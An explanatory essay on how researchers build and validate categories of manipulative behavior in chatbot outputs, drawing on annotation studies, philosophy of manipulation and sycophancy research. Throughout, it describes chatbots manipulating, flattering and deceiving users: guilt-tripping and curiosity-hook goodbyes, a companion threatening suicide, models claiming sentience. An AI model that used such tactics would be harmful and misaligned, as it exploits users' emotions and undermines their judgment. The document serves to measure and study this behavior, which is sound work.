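# Building reliable taxonomies of manipulative behavior in language model outputs

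## How categories of manipulation are made and used

People use language models, which are programs that write text in reply to text, mostly through chatbots. They ask for advice on money, health and politics, and some use the models for company. A reply can give a person reasons to weigh, but it can also manipulate her, which roughly means influencing her by getting around her judgment. To measure how often a model manipulates, researchers collect transcripts of its conversations and sort its replies into categories.

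A category is one named kind of manipulative behavior, such as guilt-tripping. A taxonomy is a set of categories meant to cover a field of behavior. People called annotators sort model replies into categories using a codebook, which contains a definition of each category, rules for applying it, and examples. When there are too many transcripts for people to read, researchers give the codebook to a language model and have it assign the categories. This model is called a model annotator or, in many papers, an LLM judge.

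Developers and outside bodies use the resulting numbers in safety evaluations, which are tests of what harm a model could do. Google DeepMind, for example, included results on harmful manipulation in the model card (the public fact sheet) for Gemini 3 Pro.

### Why one label is too coarse

The simplest evaluation, which labels each reply as manipulative or not, gives one rate for behaviors with quite different effects. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in which Gemini 3 Pro tried to shift their views or choices. A model annotator then checked the conversations about public policy for eight kinds of manipulative cue. People were less likely to change their minds when Gemini had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it had maligned some other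 group or cast doubt on the people and institutions that participants get their information from. A single label would have averaged these differences away, though they are only correlations because the researchers did not assign the cues at random.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) compared parting messages in a randomized experiment. Its 1,161 participants talked for fifteen minutes with a companion chatbot (one that plays a friend or partner), said goodbye, and received one of six replies at random, one neutral and five manipulative. On average, they stayed another 16 seconds after the neutral farewell, 42 after a plea that the chatbot existed solely for them, and 98 after a hint that it had one more thing to say. Curiosity partly explained the effect of the hint. Anger partly explained the extra typing after all five manipulative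 messages, as people wrote back to protest. A developer who knew only that "manipulative" goodbyes keep people in the app would not know which messages to train out first.

An evaluation needs a list of kinds of manipulation, but the lists in use disagree. Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025), in *ChatbotManip*, took seven kinds from the philosopher Robert Noggle. Akbulut and colleagues chose their eight from an earlier taxonomy after consulting outside academics. De Freitas and colleagues identified six by reading companion apps' replies to users who say goodbye. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) lists 17 tactics, drawing on philosophy, information ethics and moral psychology.

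A message that hints at a secret without revealing it fits none of the seven categories in *ChatbotManip*, and it fits one of Akbulut and colleagues' eight only if it amounts to a false promise. De Freitas and colleagues have a category for it. A chatbot that relied on such messages would therefore appear manipulative under one list but not under another. Contro and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on definitions and do not present their list as complete. Anyone who publishes a rate of manipulation should give readers some explanation of why the categories and their boundaries are the right ones to use.

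### The dinner exchange

The running example is an invented exchange. A woman talking with a companion chatbot writes that she must leave for dinner. The chatbot replies that it had noticed something about her that it wanted to share, and that it will wait alone.

Real companion apps produce similar text. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, and 13 of them also shared chat excerpts. The chatbots coaxed people into staying and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. The dinner reply is milder, which makes it hard to label.

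One annotator focuses on the word "alone" and labels the reply guilt-tripping, which Contro and colleagues define as inducing guilt in someone for not wanting to comply with a request. Another focuses on what the chatbot had noticed and labels the reply a curiosity hook. De Freitas and colleagues would classify it as fear of missing out, since it offers a reward for staying. A third annotator applies both labels, one for each half of the reply. A fourth applies neither, because the chatbot asked for nothing and let her go, and a friend might have said the same.

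These annotators all worked carefully, but they disagree about whether guilt-tripping requires an explicit request or only an implied one, whether one reply can have two labels, and whether it matters that the company behind the app profits when people stay. Rereading the transcript will not settle these questions, so someone has to decide them and write the decisions down.

### From transcripts to a reported rate

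A researcher might want to measure how often companion chatbots treat a goodbye this way. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide this kind of measurement into four levels: the broad concept, an explicit definition of it, the instruments for measuring it (guidelines, classifiers, scoring rules) and the measurements. Separating the levels lets people argue about the definition without also arguing about the software. In practice, the process involves smaller steps, and an error can enter at every one.

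The researcher first needs transcripts, and their source limits what the results can describe. Akbulut and colleagues applied their categories both to conversations with real participants and to synthetic ones, in which a second model played the participant. When instructed to manipulate, the model used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of its replies to real people and 64.5% of its replies in the synthetic dialogues. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how real and simulated people converse. Real transcripts can also be unrepresentative. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 users who said that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. Because the sample includes only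 people who reported harm, that figure should not be read as a rate for chatbot users in general.

Researchers can take their categories from theory, as Contro and colleagues did, or build them up from the transcripts. Many combine the two approaches. Moore and colleagues combined themes from their reading with clinical descriptions of delusion, starting with 53 codes and ending with 28. A taxonomy can lack a category it needs or merge categories that should stay separate. If it has no category for curiosity hooks, half of the dinner reply is left out of the study, and no one can tell from the results that it is missing.

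A codebook tells annotators how to apply each category, and vague instructions produce disagreement that can be mistaken for carelessness. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), three people and 13 language models classified a set of texts, then classified them again using a revised codebook with clearer definitions, firmer inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Some of the increase may have come from practice, since they had seen the texts before. But the people and texts were the same both times, so much of the earlier disagreement probably came from the wording. Two of the smaller models did worse with the longer instructions.

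People then annotate the outputs. They get tired and make mistakes, but the choice of annotators is a larger concern because it can change the labels. Wallach and colleagues consider linguists, members of the groups that the texts concern, and crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay), who cost less but need more training. On a small set of difficult replies, Akbulut and colleagues found that the labels of academic experts matched those of laypeople no better than chance. An expert in influence might recognize a retention tactic in the dinner reply where a lay reader sees ordinary politeness.

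Researchers test whether labels depend on who assigned them by having several annotators label the same replies and computing an agreement coefficient, which usually runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. An overall figure can hide disagreement about individual categories. In *ChatbotManip*, the coefficient was 0.61 for whether a conversation was manipulative at all, but ranged from 0.17 to 0.59 for particular kinds of manipulation, so annotators often agreed that a conversation was manipulative without agreeing on the kind.

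How a study handles disputed replies also affects its results. De Freitas and colleagues analyzed only the replies on which both coders agreed. Their agreement coefficients were 0.91 and above, so this rule excluded very few replies. A study with weaker agreement that followed the same rule would discard the replies that resemble the dinner exchange, and its reported rate of manipulation would cover only the easy cases.

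Once people agree well enough, a model can do most of the labeling. Moore and colleagues had a Gemini model score every message from 0 to 10 for each code, and for most codes they counted a 7 or higher as a match. On 560 messages that the researchers had also labeled, the model's agreement with them was 0.566, close to the 0.613 they reached among themselves. This approach does not always work. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) wanted a classifier that could warn users of manipulation during a chat. Two of the researchers labeled 100 replies and agreed with each other at 0.352 to 0.486, but the model agreed with them at only 0.010 to 0.106. They abandoned the classifier and instead had their own manipulative chatbot record its tactic before each reply.

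A model annotator can repeat one mistake across a whole collection, whereas a person's mistakes tend to be scattered. Adding a second model may not expose the mistake. In *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), two models sorted documents using the same codebook, whose categories included "assassination" and "other". Of 50 documents that belonged under "other", one model wrongly put 15 under "assassination". The second model put 9 there, all of them among those 15. This overlap suggests a common source of error, such as the shared codebook.

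Adding category rates can overstate the overall rate of manipulation, because one reply can belong to several categories. Suppose that of 100 replies, 10 contain only guilt-tripping, 10 contain only a curiosity hook, and 5 contain both. The overall rate is 25%. Each category has a rate of 15%, and adding the two gives 30% because the 5 replies with both are counted twice.

The choice of denominator can change a published percentage by several points. De Freitas and colleagues collected 200 goodbye replies from each of six apps. Their headline rate of manipulative replies, 37.4%, is 374 out of 1,000 because it excludes Flourish, a wellness app that produced none. Including Flourish's 200 replies lowers the rate to 31.2%. They also report 34.22% for the most common tactic, making users feel they are leaving too soon, but that is a share of the manipulative replies only. The tactic appears in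 12.8% of all replies from the other five apps.

Last, someone reports the result and leaves out the conditions under which it was measured. A headline about how often Gemini manipulates people could quote any of three rates that Akbulut and colleagues found. The rate was 30.3% in conversations about public policy where the model was instructed to use manipulative cues, 8.8% when it had a hidden goal but no such instructions, and 1.9% in synthetic dialogues where its only task was to help the simulated participant decide.

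### Reliability and validity

Most of the checks along this chain test reliability, the degree to which repeated or independent annotation gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which a category measures what it is named for. Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, illustrates reliability with two thermometers. The mercury thermometer's readings vary by a tenth of a degree and the infrared thermometer's by four tenths, so the mercury thermometer is more reliable. It could still be inaccurate, since a thermometer that always read three degrees too high would be perfectly reliable.

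Manipulation is closer to what *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) calls an unobservable construct than to temperature, where one can at least check a reading against a better instrument. The paper's simplest example is socioeconomic status, which researchers can't observe directly and instead infer from things like income. The inference rests on assumptions, and the measure can diverge from the concept it is meant to capture. Annotators similarly have to infer manipulation from the words in a transcript.

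To end disputes over the dinner exchange, a researcher could write a strict rule that labels a reply as guilt-tripping whenever the user says goodbye and the chatbot mentions being alone. Every annotator would then label the dinner reply the same way, and the agreement coefficient would be 1. But the rule would also include a chatbot that says it is happy on its own and hopes the user enjoys her meal, and it would miss one that asks how she can leave after everything it has told her tonight. The annotators' labels would consistently measure mentions of being alone rather than guilt-tripping.

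Agreement still matters. Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL* treats reliability as a prerequisite for showing validity. If the codebook allows only one right answer and annotators split evenly on whether the dinner reply is guilt-tripping, half of their labels are wrong. Low agreement therefore counts against a category, but a category with high agreement may still be invalid for other reasons.

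The farewell study shows that coders can agree on a label that may not describe a message's effect. The coders agreed almost perfectly, but they had also developed the categories themselves, so their agreement is weaker evidence that other people could apply the same definitions consistently. Some of the messages seemed designed to make people feel guilty. In the experiment that followed, De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how guilty they had felt, and guilt did not explain why people stayed after any of the messages. The researchers had partly expected this, because guilt depends on closeness and a single short chat creates little of it. A label such as "guilt appeal" may therefore describe the wording well but not its effect on someone new to the companion. People who have talked with the same companion every night for months may react differently, but the experiment included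 none.

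## What counts as manipulation in a transcript

The coders in the farewell study agreed on which messages appealed to guilt, but philosophers differ on whether an appeal to guilt is manipulation. Some judge by how a message affects a person's reasoning, others by whether she notices the effect, what the speaker cares about, or what happens to her afterwards. An annotator has only the transcript, which is good evidence for some of these things and almost none for others.

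Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, compares definitions to searchlights because each illuminates some cases and leaves others dark. In one of his examples, a health assistant draws on a user's recent purchases and tells him, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." Researchers who define manipulation as social pressure will recognize it in this reply immediately, but those who define it as hidden influence may not, because the shaming is open.

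### Bypassed reason, hidden influence and indifference

*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026), begins with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans. Irving has failed to persuade her with reasons, so he might charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty, make her doubt her own judgment or threaten to sulk. People call all of these tactics manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

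One answer is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this definition covers subliminal advertising (if it worked the way people imagine) but none of Irving's tactics, because Tonya keeps deliberating through all of them. If bypassing reason includes any non-rational influence, the definition also covers graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. Some philosophers therefore say that manipulation damages reasoning without bypassing it. Massimo Renzo, for instance, argues that manipulators exploit a person's ability to act on reasons to make her respond badly to the reasons she has.

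Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery. The manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that the manipulator thinks apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, so a guilt trip is an attempt to make someone feel guilt they have no good reason to feel. Nagging and sulking involve no obvious trick, and other philosophers classify them as pressure, meaning that they make refusing unpleasant, but not enough to amount to coercion.

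An annotator can apply the trickery view to the dinner exchange using only the transcript. She has to decide whether a woman who stops chatting to eat has done anything to feel guilty about. Most people would say no, but this is a moral judgment, and annotators who believe that companions deserve some loyalty will judge differently.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), written with targeted advertising and political campaigns in mind, defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her. The weaknesses include biases that nearly everyone shares and fears particular to one person. Annotators who see only one evening's messages have trouble with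 these personal fears, because they can't tell whether "alone" is a stock phrase or whether the woman told the app months ago that she is terrified of abandoning people.

Guilt trips are the standard objection to this definition. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* borrows a case from Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father thinks the city is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She cancels, though she may know exactly what he is doing. Susser and colleagues had already addressed such cases, arguing that people who guilt-trip openly have probably tried to hide their strategy and failed, so they have attempted manipulation without succeeding.

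Klenk objects that if manipulation must stay hidden to count, whether someone manipulated depends on how alert the victim was. Suppose two women receive the dinner reply. One sees through it, writes "nice try" and leaves, while the other stays for half an hour without knowing why. Annotators would have to label the identical messages differently, and they would have to read the user's answer before labeling the chatbot's reply. Counting attempts as manipulation avoids this, but gives up part of the original definition.

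Klenk's alternative has two conditions. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and doesn't care whether that method reveals to that person any reasons for doing so. The manipulator would have chosen the method even if it revealed none. Klenk first called this carelessness and later indifference because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, "careless" made people think of lazy manipulators instead of scheming ones. The definition covers open guilt trips and many things parents do with small children, and Klenk accepts that manipulation in his sense is often permissible.

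Indifference is a fact about the speaker, but there are signs of it in the text. In the dinner reply, the chatbot gives the woman no reason to stay that she could weigh. It mentions that it noticed something, which might be a reason, but doesn't tell her what it was. An annotator can see this without a theory of what goes on inside the model.

Some philosophers have given up on a single definition. Shlomo Cohen argues that influences resemble the clearest cases of manipulation to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. Similarly, under the taxonomy in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, an action can count as manipulation without having every listed feature. A post on a Cardiff University blog, *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories*, objects that such "laundry lists" leave it unclear what unites the features and give designers and regulators little guidance. Two annotators can also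 give a reply the same label because of entirely different features, which makes their agreement look better than it is. Recording each feature separately would expose this. It also fits Barnhill's advice to identify the feature that makes people suspicious and ask whether that sort of influence is objectionable.

### Which conditions the text can show

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier definitions and arranges their conditions along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The paper is concerned with systems that come to manipulate people without their designers wanting it. Adding the conditions from Klenk and from Susser and colleagues gives six things to look for in the dinner reply.

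| Condition | What has to be true | What the dinner reply shows | Where better evidence lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing the user would have raised the model's reward in training | Nothing | The training set-up |
| Intent | The model's behavior fits a plan for reaching some goal | Very little | The model's instructions; tests that change what the reply can achieve |
| Covertness | The user is unaware of how the reply is meant to influence her | Open wording, unstated aim | The user herself |
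| Exploited weakness | The reply plays on a bias or fear | An appeal to sympathy and curiosity | Earlier conversations |
| Indifference to reasons | The speaker does not care whether the reply reveals reasons | No reason that she could weigh | How the model came to favor such replies |
| Harm | She ends up worse off, or her reasoning suffers | Nothing about how her evening went | Follow-up and a comparison group |

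Carroll and colleagues define incentives precisely using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with nodes for a system's decisions, the parts of the world those decisions affect, and the reward that training increases. If a path runs from a decision through the user's state of mind to the reward, the system has an incentive to change that state of mind. For a companion app that trains its model on session length, the path would run from the model's farewell to the user's reluctance to leave, then to a longer session and a higher reward.

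None of this appears in a transcript, and a model can have an incentive without acting on it. A model can also produce a guilt trip without any incentive, by imitating novels in its training data. When Carroll and colleagues wrote their paper, nobody had applied these diagrams to language models.

Covertness is harder to judge than it looks because a definition must first specify what the user fails to notice. Klenk's 2024 paper lists three candidates: the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, and how the system generated the message. The third would make all undisclosed AI writing manipulative. In the health-assistant case, the shaming is obvious, but the user may not realize that the assistant went through his purchases. Researchers could ask users whether they noticed such things, but Carroll and colleagues warn that people misunderstand these systems and that asking can prompt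 them to say yes.

Carroll and colleagues still think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that someone who knows about an influence is persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. Janice is a counterexample. She knows what her father is doing and may resent it, but he hasn't coerced her, because she could still get on the plane. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) more cautiously treats covertness as a proxy for manipulation that is good on average but sometimes misleading, an approach that suits annotation better.

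### Whether a language model has to intend it

The main reason to require intent is to exclude accidents. A system still trying out behaviors at random might produce a harmful, covert message once and never again. Carroll and colleagues think a definition that counts this as manipulation is too lax, even if training would have rewarded the message. In their sense of the word, a system "intends" a behavior if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behavior affects some objective, whether or not it has a mind.

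Intent is hard to measure. Carroll and colleagues discuss a proposal by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner that counts an action as intended if the system performed it, had an alternative, and expected it to do at least as well as any other action, according to the system's own world model and utility function. But researchers can't simply read a utility function off a language model. Work on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter people and agree with them, has mostly set motives aside. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) do the same in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, arguing that intent is "not directly observable in most empirical settings."

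Even for people, the requirement may be too strong. Noggle's entry reports Marcia Baron's view that it is enough to aim at getting one's way and be reckless about how. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty and seem meant to, but Joan has no conscious intention of doing this. Young children also behave manipulatively before they can form complicated intentions. A defender of the requirement can answer that neither Joan nor the children are manipulating anyone, but this is hard to believe, especially of the children.

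Several positions lie between requiring intent and ignoring it. One is that designers are to blame if they did not take enough care to prevent manipulation. Another is that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or do something "manipulation-like". *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, also on the Cardiff blog, requires influence to be non-accidental rather than intentional, which is easier to establish for a recommender system or a chatbot.

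Researchers can also test for the thin kind of intent by experiment. Carroll and colleagues point to a method that changes the causal links around a system and checks whether its behavior changes to match. For the dinner exchange, researchers might put the companion in conversations where mentions of loneliness no longer keep people talking. If the model switched to another way of keeping them talking, it would look as if it were planning. This test requires many transcripts from deliberately altered conditions, so an annotator can't carry it out by reading a single reply.

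When labeling transcripts, it is better to leave intent out of the category definitions and investigate it separately. Some accidental replies may then be labeled manipulative, but random slips would barely affect a rate measured over thousands of replies. A manipulative habit picked up from novels would affect the rate, and should, because the user reads the same words whether the model planned them or copied them.

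Some experiments avoid having to infer a chatbot's goal by assigning it one. Smith and colleagues define AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective hidden from her. They knew the objective because they built the manipulative chatbot themselves. Anyone applying their definition to the logs of a commercial app would have to guess the objective.

The annotator who thought a friend might have written the dinner reply raises a different doubt, about whether ordinary human standards apply to a model's output. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against manipulation than people usually apply to one another. On that view, the reply could count as manipulation even if the same words from a friend would not.

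### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is damage to a person's reasoning from the way someone influences her, and in their view manipulation always involves it. Outcome harm occurs when the manipulation works and the resulting belief or action is against her interests. They build on *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed and colleagues, 2024), which holds that deception always carries high process harm because it bypasses rational decision-making.

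An example in Noggle's entry supports the idea of process harm. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. She is better off, yet most people would still prefer that he had found another way. The claim that manipulation always damages autonomy is less certain. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy needs to show it with data.

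Assessing outcome harm requires data beyond the transcript. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. To apply this to the dinner exchange, a researcher would have to know what the woman would have done after a neutral goodbye and whether that evening would have been better for her. If she dreaded the dinner, staying home might count as a benefit. Carroll and colleagues see no way to distinguish harm from benefit for beliefs and preferences without taking sides on contested values.

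As Akbulut and colleagues note, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative practices only when they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". The article, as adopted in 2024, also requires the use of subliminal techniques or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, with the objective or effect of materially distorting behavior by appreciably impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision. A recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) adds that the provider need not have intended the harm. An annotator could identify a suspicious technique from a transcript but could rarely establish that the other conditions were met.

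Whether we define manipulation by process or by outcome changes which exchanges count. If the woman laughs at the dinner reply and leaves, there was an attempt but no bad outcome. If she stays and misses half the meal, the outcome was slightly bad, but far less serious than the Act requires. A chatbot that gives honest but mistaken medical advice might cause serious harm without manipulating anyone.

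Some proposed American laws rely even more heavily on consequences. Ye and colleagues describe a California bill, SB 1119, that defines "excessively sycophantic" behavior as behavior likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". To comply, a company would need to know which replies are likely to have that effect, but the bill does not specify them.

Akbulut and colleagues measure both process harm and outcome harm. Before a model's release, testers can reliably observe its behavior, but they cannot ethically cause volunteers significant harm in order to study it. The researchers therefore use cue counts as a proxy for process harm, and shifts in participants' views and choices as a proxy for outcome harm. Propensity (how often a model tries to manipulate) did not consistently predict success, so a category that captures the process cannot replace one that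 captures the outcome.

### Neighboring concepts

Most definitions contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as using honest, rational arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. Suppose the companion had reminded the woman that these dinners always leave her exhausted and asked whether she still wanted to go. The reminder is true and relevant, but under Klenk's definition it would still be manipulation if the model had learned in training to bring up whatever keeps people in the app. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he gives the similar example of a politician who cares nothing about the environment but wins office with good arguments for protecting it. Her words alone would not reveal this, so annotators would have to guess if a codebook required them to identify such cases.

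Carroll et al., Susser et al. and Akbulut et al. all treat deception, which means causing false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation. In a borderline case, a user asks whether to take a flight, and the chatbot lists several recent plane crashes. Every statement in the reply is true, and Carroll et al. use nearly the same example to show that one can manipulate by telling the truth.

Whether a misleading list of real crashes is also deception depends on the definition. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) draws on research on animal signals and defines deception as causing false beliefs that benefit the system. *Behavioral and Strategic Deception in Large Language Models* uses a broader definition that includes hallucinated facts, which benefit nobody. All 35 benchmarks it examines test for outright misstatement, and none targets "pragmatic distortion", the category that would most naturally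 include such a list.

Coercion leaves a person with only one acceptable option. Suppose a companion app tells a woman it will erase two years of shared conversations if she leaves. This may come close to coercion if she treats those conversations as a diary, but it is a clumsy bluff if she hardly uses the app. Annotators would need to know what she stands to lose and whether the app can delete the conversations. Klenk counts a similar threat, by a husband who says he will hurt himself unless his wife eats his cooking, as a clear case of manipulation.

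Nudges alter the setting in which people choose, usually for their own good. A health chatbot that tells a patient a surgery has a 90% survival rate will probably get more agreement than one that reports a 10% death rate. Defenders of nudging point out that the chatbot has to phrase the figure somehow. In his entry, Noggle responds with the example of a man on a subway train so packed that people can't avoid bumping into each other, who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. The fact that some influence is unavoidable does not excuse exploiting it on purpose. But both phrasings of the surgery's risk are equally accurate, so an annotator with only one transcript cannot tell whether the phrasing was chosen deliberately or arbitrarily. Comparing many transcripts might show that the model uses the survival rate only for surgeries its operator sells.

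Dark patterns are tricks that designers build into websites and apps, such as making a subscription much harder to cancel than to start. Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, argue that with chatbots this kind of influence is moving from visible buttons into default settings, suggestions and conversation, where it is harder to spot. A chatbot that ends every answer by offering to do one more thing is a borderline case. Any single offer may be helpful, and the pattern appears only over a long session, so annotators who label replies one at a time would miss it.

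### What happened to the word "sycophancy"

Sycophancy overlaps with manipulation when agreement or praise steers someone. Suppose the woman writes that she is skipping the dinner because her sister was rude last time, and the chatbot tells her she is right to put herself first. That may be kindness, a habit of agreeing learned from human ratings, or a way of keeping her online. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, object that the single label hides distinct tactics, such as reinforcing a person's existing beliefs and influencing them through emotion.

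Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on AI sycophancy published from 2023 to 2026 and found that the term covers a wide range of behaviors. They sorted these by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and whether it does so explicitly or implicitly. They then divided these groups further into eight categories, and a paper could belong to several. Forty-four papers studied models that openly abandon a correct answer in favor of the user's mistake, while only one studied models that implicitly defer to a user's competence or status, for instance by lowering their standards. Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on the SycEval benchmark, which tests whether models give in to factual objections, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests validation and framing in personal advice. Both results can be correct because the benchmarks measure different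 behaviors.

Ye and colleagues then asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviors from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Almost all (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem. On average, they rated sycophancy about a user's position as sycophantic whether it was explicit (1.13) or implicit (1.20). For sycophancy directed at the person, they rated explicit forms such as unwarranted praise as sycophantic (1.15) but implicit forms as close to neutral (0.14).

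Individual experts also disagreed a great deal. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.184, meaning that less than a fifth of the variation came from differences between the behaviors and the rest from differences between raters and noise. Averaging all 106 experts' ratings raised reliability to 0.960, but few annotation projects can hire that many. With three experts, the standard formula for averaged ratings gives a reliability of only about 0.40.

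"Manipulation" has at least as many competing definitions as "sycophancy", so a small team that only asks its annotators whether a reply is manipulative should expect similar trouble. The team can instead ask about a narrower behavior, such as whether the model changes from a correct to an incorrect position after a user objects. Ye and colleagues' experts rated this behavior the most sycophantic, and an annotator who knows the right answer can check for it in the transcript.

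## Categories taken from existing theory

Philosophers, psychologists and web designers have described manipulative tactics for decades. A team that wants narrower behaviors to ask about can take categories from their work and look for them in transcripts. Qualitative researchers call this deductive coding, because the team chooses the categories before reading the material.

The team chooses a source, selects and adapts some of its categories, defines them for model-written text, and then collects or generates conversations to label.

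### From an encyclopedia entry to seven tactics

Contro and colleagues went through all four steps to build *ChatbotManip*, a set of simulated conversations between a chatbot and a user. They considered George Simon's *In Sheep's Clothing*, a popular psychology book about manipulative people that an earlier dataset had used, and Noggle's encyclopedia entry. They chose Noggle's entry because they wanted members of the public to do the labeling. Most people already talk about peer pressure, one of Noggle's tactics, but few would describe a colleague as "brandishing anger", one of Simon's.

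They selected seven tactics whose use they considered hard to justify. Guilt-tripping is one, and the other six are:

- Peer pressure: suggesting that a refusal will make the person look worse to friends or peers.
- Negging: making her feel bad about herself and implying that agreeing would help.
- Reciprocity pressure: doing her a small favor first, so that she feels obliged.
- Gaslighting: making her doubt her own judgment, so that she relies more on the manipulator's.
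- Emotional blackmail: threatening to sulk, withdraw friendship or punish her in some similar way.
- Fear enhancement: drawing attention to something she fears about refusing and intensifying the fear.

Noggle uses Irving's tactics as examples to lead up to the question of what manipulation is, not as a taxonomy. They include charm and nagging, neither of which became one of the seven categories. Leaving out charm makes sense if the aim is to collect tactics that nearly everyone condemns, but then no category covers a chatbot that wins people over with compliments.

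The third step was to define the tactics for a model's output, but the definitions changed very little. All seven still describe a "manipulator" who makes a request and a "target" who might refuse it, as in an exchange between two people. A companion chatbot can threaten to withdraw its friendship, but it is hard to imagine an airport assistant doing so.

Contro and colleagues generated conversations using a prompt with slots for the tactic, the scenario, the user's options and the option that the chatbot should push. In one example, an assistant called FamilyPass helps parents take small children through airport security and has to guilt-trip them into paying for a faster line. The researchers included a definition of guilt-tripping in the prompt and asked the model to write both sides of the conversation, then score how well the result represented the tactic. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and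 Llama 3.1 wrote the conversations, on subjects from shopping to past referendums.

Annotators recognized the intended tactic in 92% of the gaslighting conversations but only 61% of those meant to contain emotional blackmail. The gap may mean that some human tactics suit chatbots badly. The models may also have written weak examples, or annotators may have mistaken the threats for guilt trips.

### What two other teams kept

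The earlier dataset based on Simon's book, *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest because it contains no chatbots. Wang, Yang and colleagues labeled film dialogue. With advice from a psychology expert and feedback from their annotators, they settled on 11 techniques: denial, evasion, feigning innocence, rationalization, playing the victim, playing the servant (passing off selfish motives as service to a noble cause), shaming or belittlement, intimidation, brandishing anger, accusation, and persuasion or seduction.

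Several of these categories presuppose that the manipulator has already done something wrong, which he then denies, calls an accident, excuses, or distracts from by posing as the victim. People often do this in quarrels, but a chatbot usually has nothing to deny when its user is leaving for dinner. "Persuasion or seduction" is too broad. It covers charm, emotional appeals and even logical reasoning if they make someone lower her defenses, so it includes the rational persuasion that most definitions contrast with manipulation.

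Wang and colleagues also labeled five vulnerabilities in the person being manipulated: naivety, dependency, over-responsibility, over-intellectualization (always finding a good reason for the other person's hurtful behavior) and low self-esteem. None of the later lists in this section has an equivalent, although the definition by Susser and colleagues depends on exploited weaknesses. A team might drop these labels because, of the 2,818 dialogues that a majority of annotators called manipulative, only 731 had a vulnerability that at least two of the three annotators picked.

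Akbulut and colleagues began with the 37 model features listed in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. The paper groups these features under six mechanisms: trust and rapport, anthropomorphism, personalization, deception and lack of transparency, manipulative strategies, and changes to the setting in which people choose. El-Sayed and colleagues compiled the list from a literature review and workshops with academics, and kept only mechanisms with clear links to persuasion in published research. This makes every entry defensible, but it excludes anything that nobody had studied yet.

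Akbulut and colleagues then consulted outside experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. They ended up with the eight cues considered most vital for tracking threats to a person's ability to think a decision through:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning (turning someone against another group, or blaming it unfairly)
- doubt in the user's environment (such as the news or the people around her)
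- doubt in the user's own perception
- false promises
- social conformity pressure
- false urgency or scarcity

Most of the eight categories come from a single mechanism, manipulative strategies. Gaslighting is now part of "doubt in the user's perception", and scapegoating is grouped with othering. Threats no longer appear, perhaps because Akbulut and colleagues treat coercion separately. Guilt and urgency are new, at least in name.

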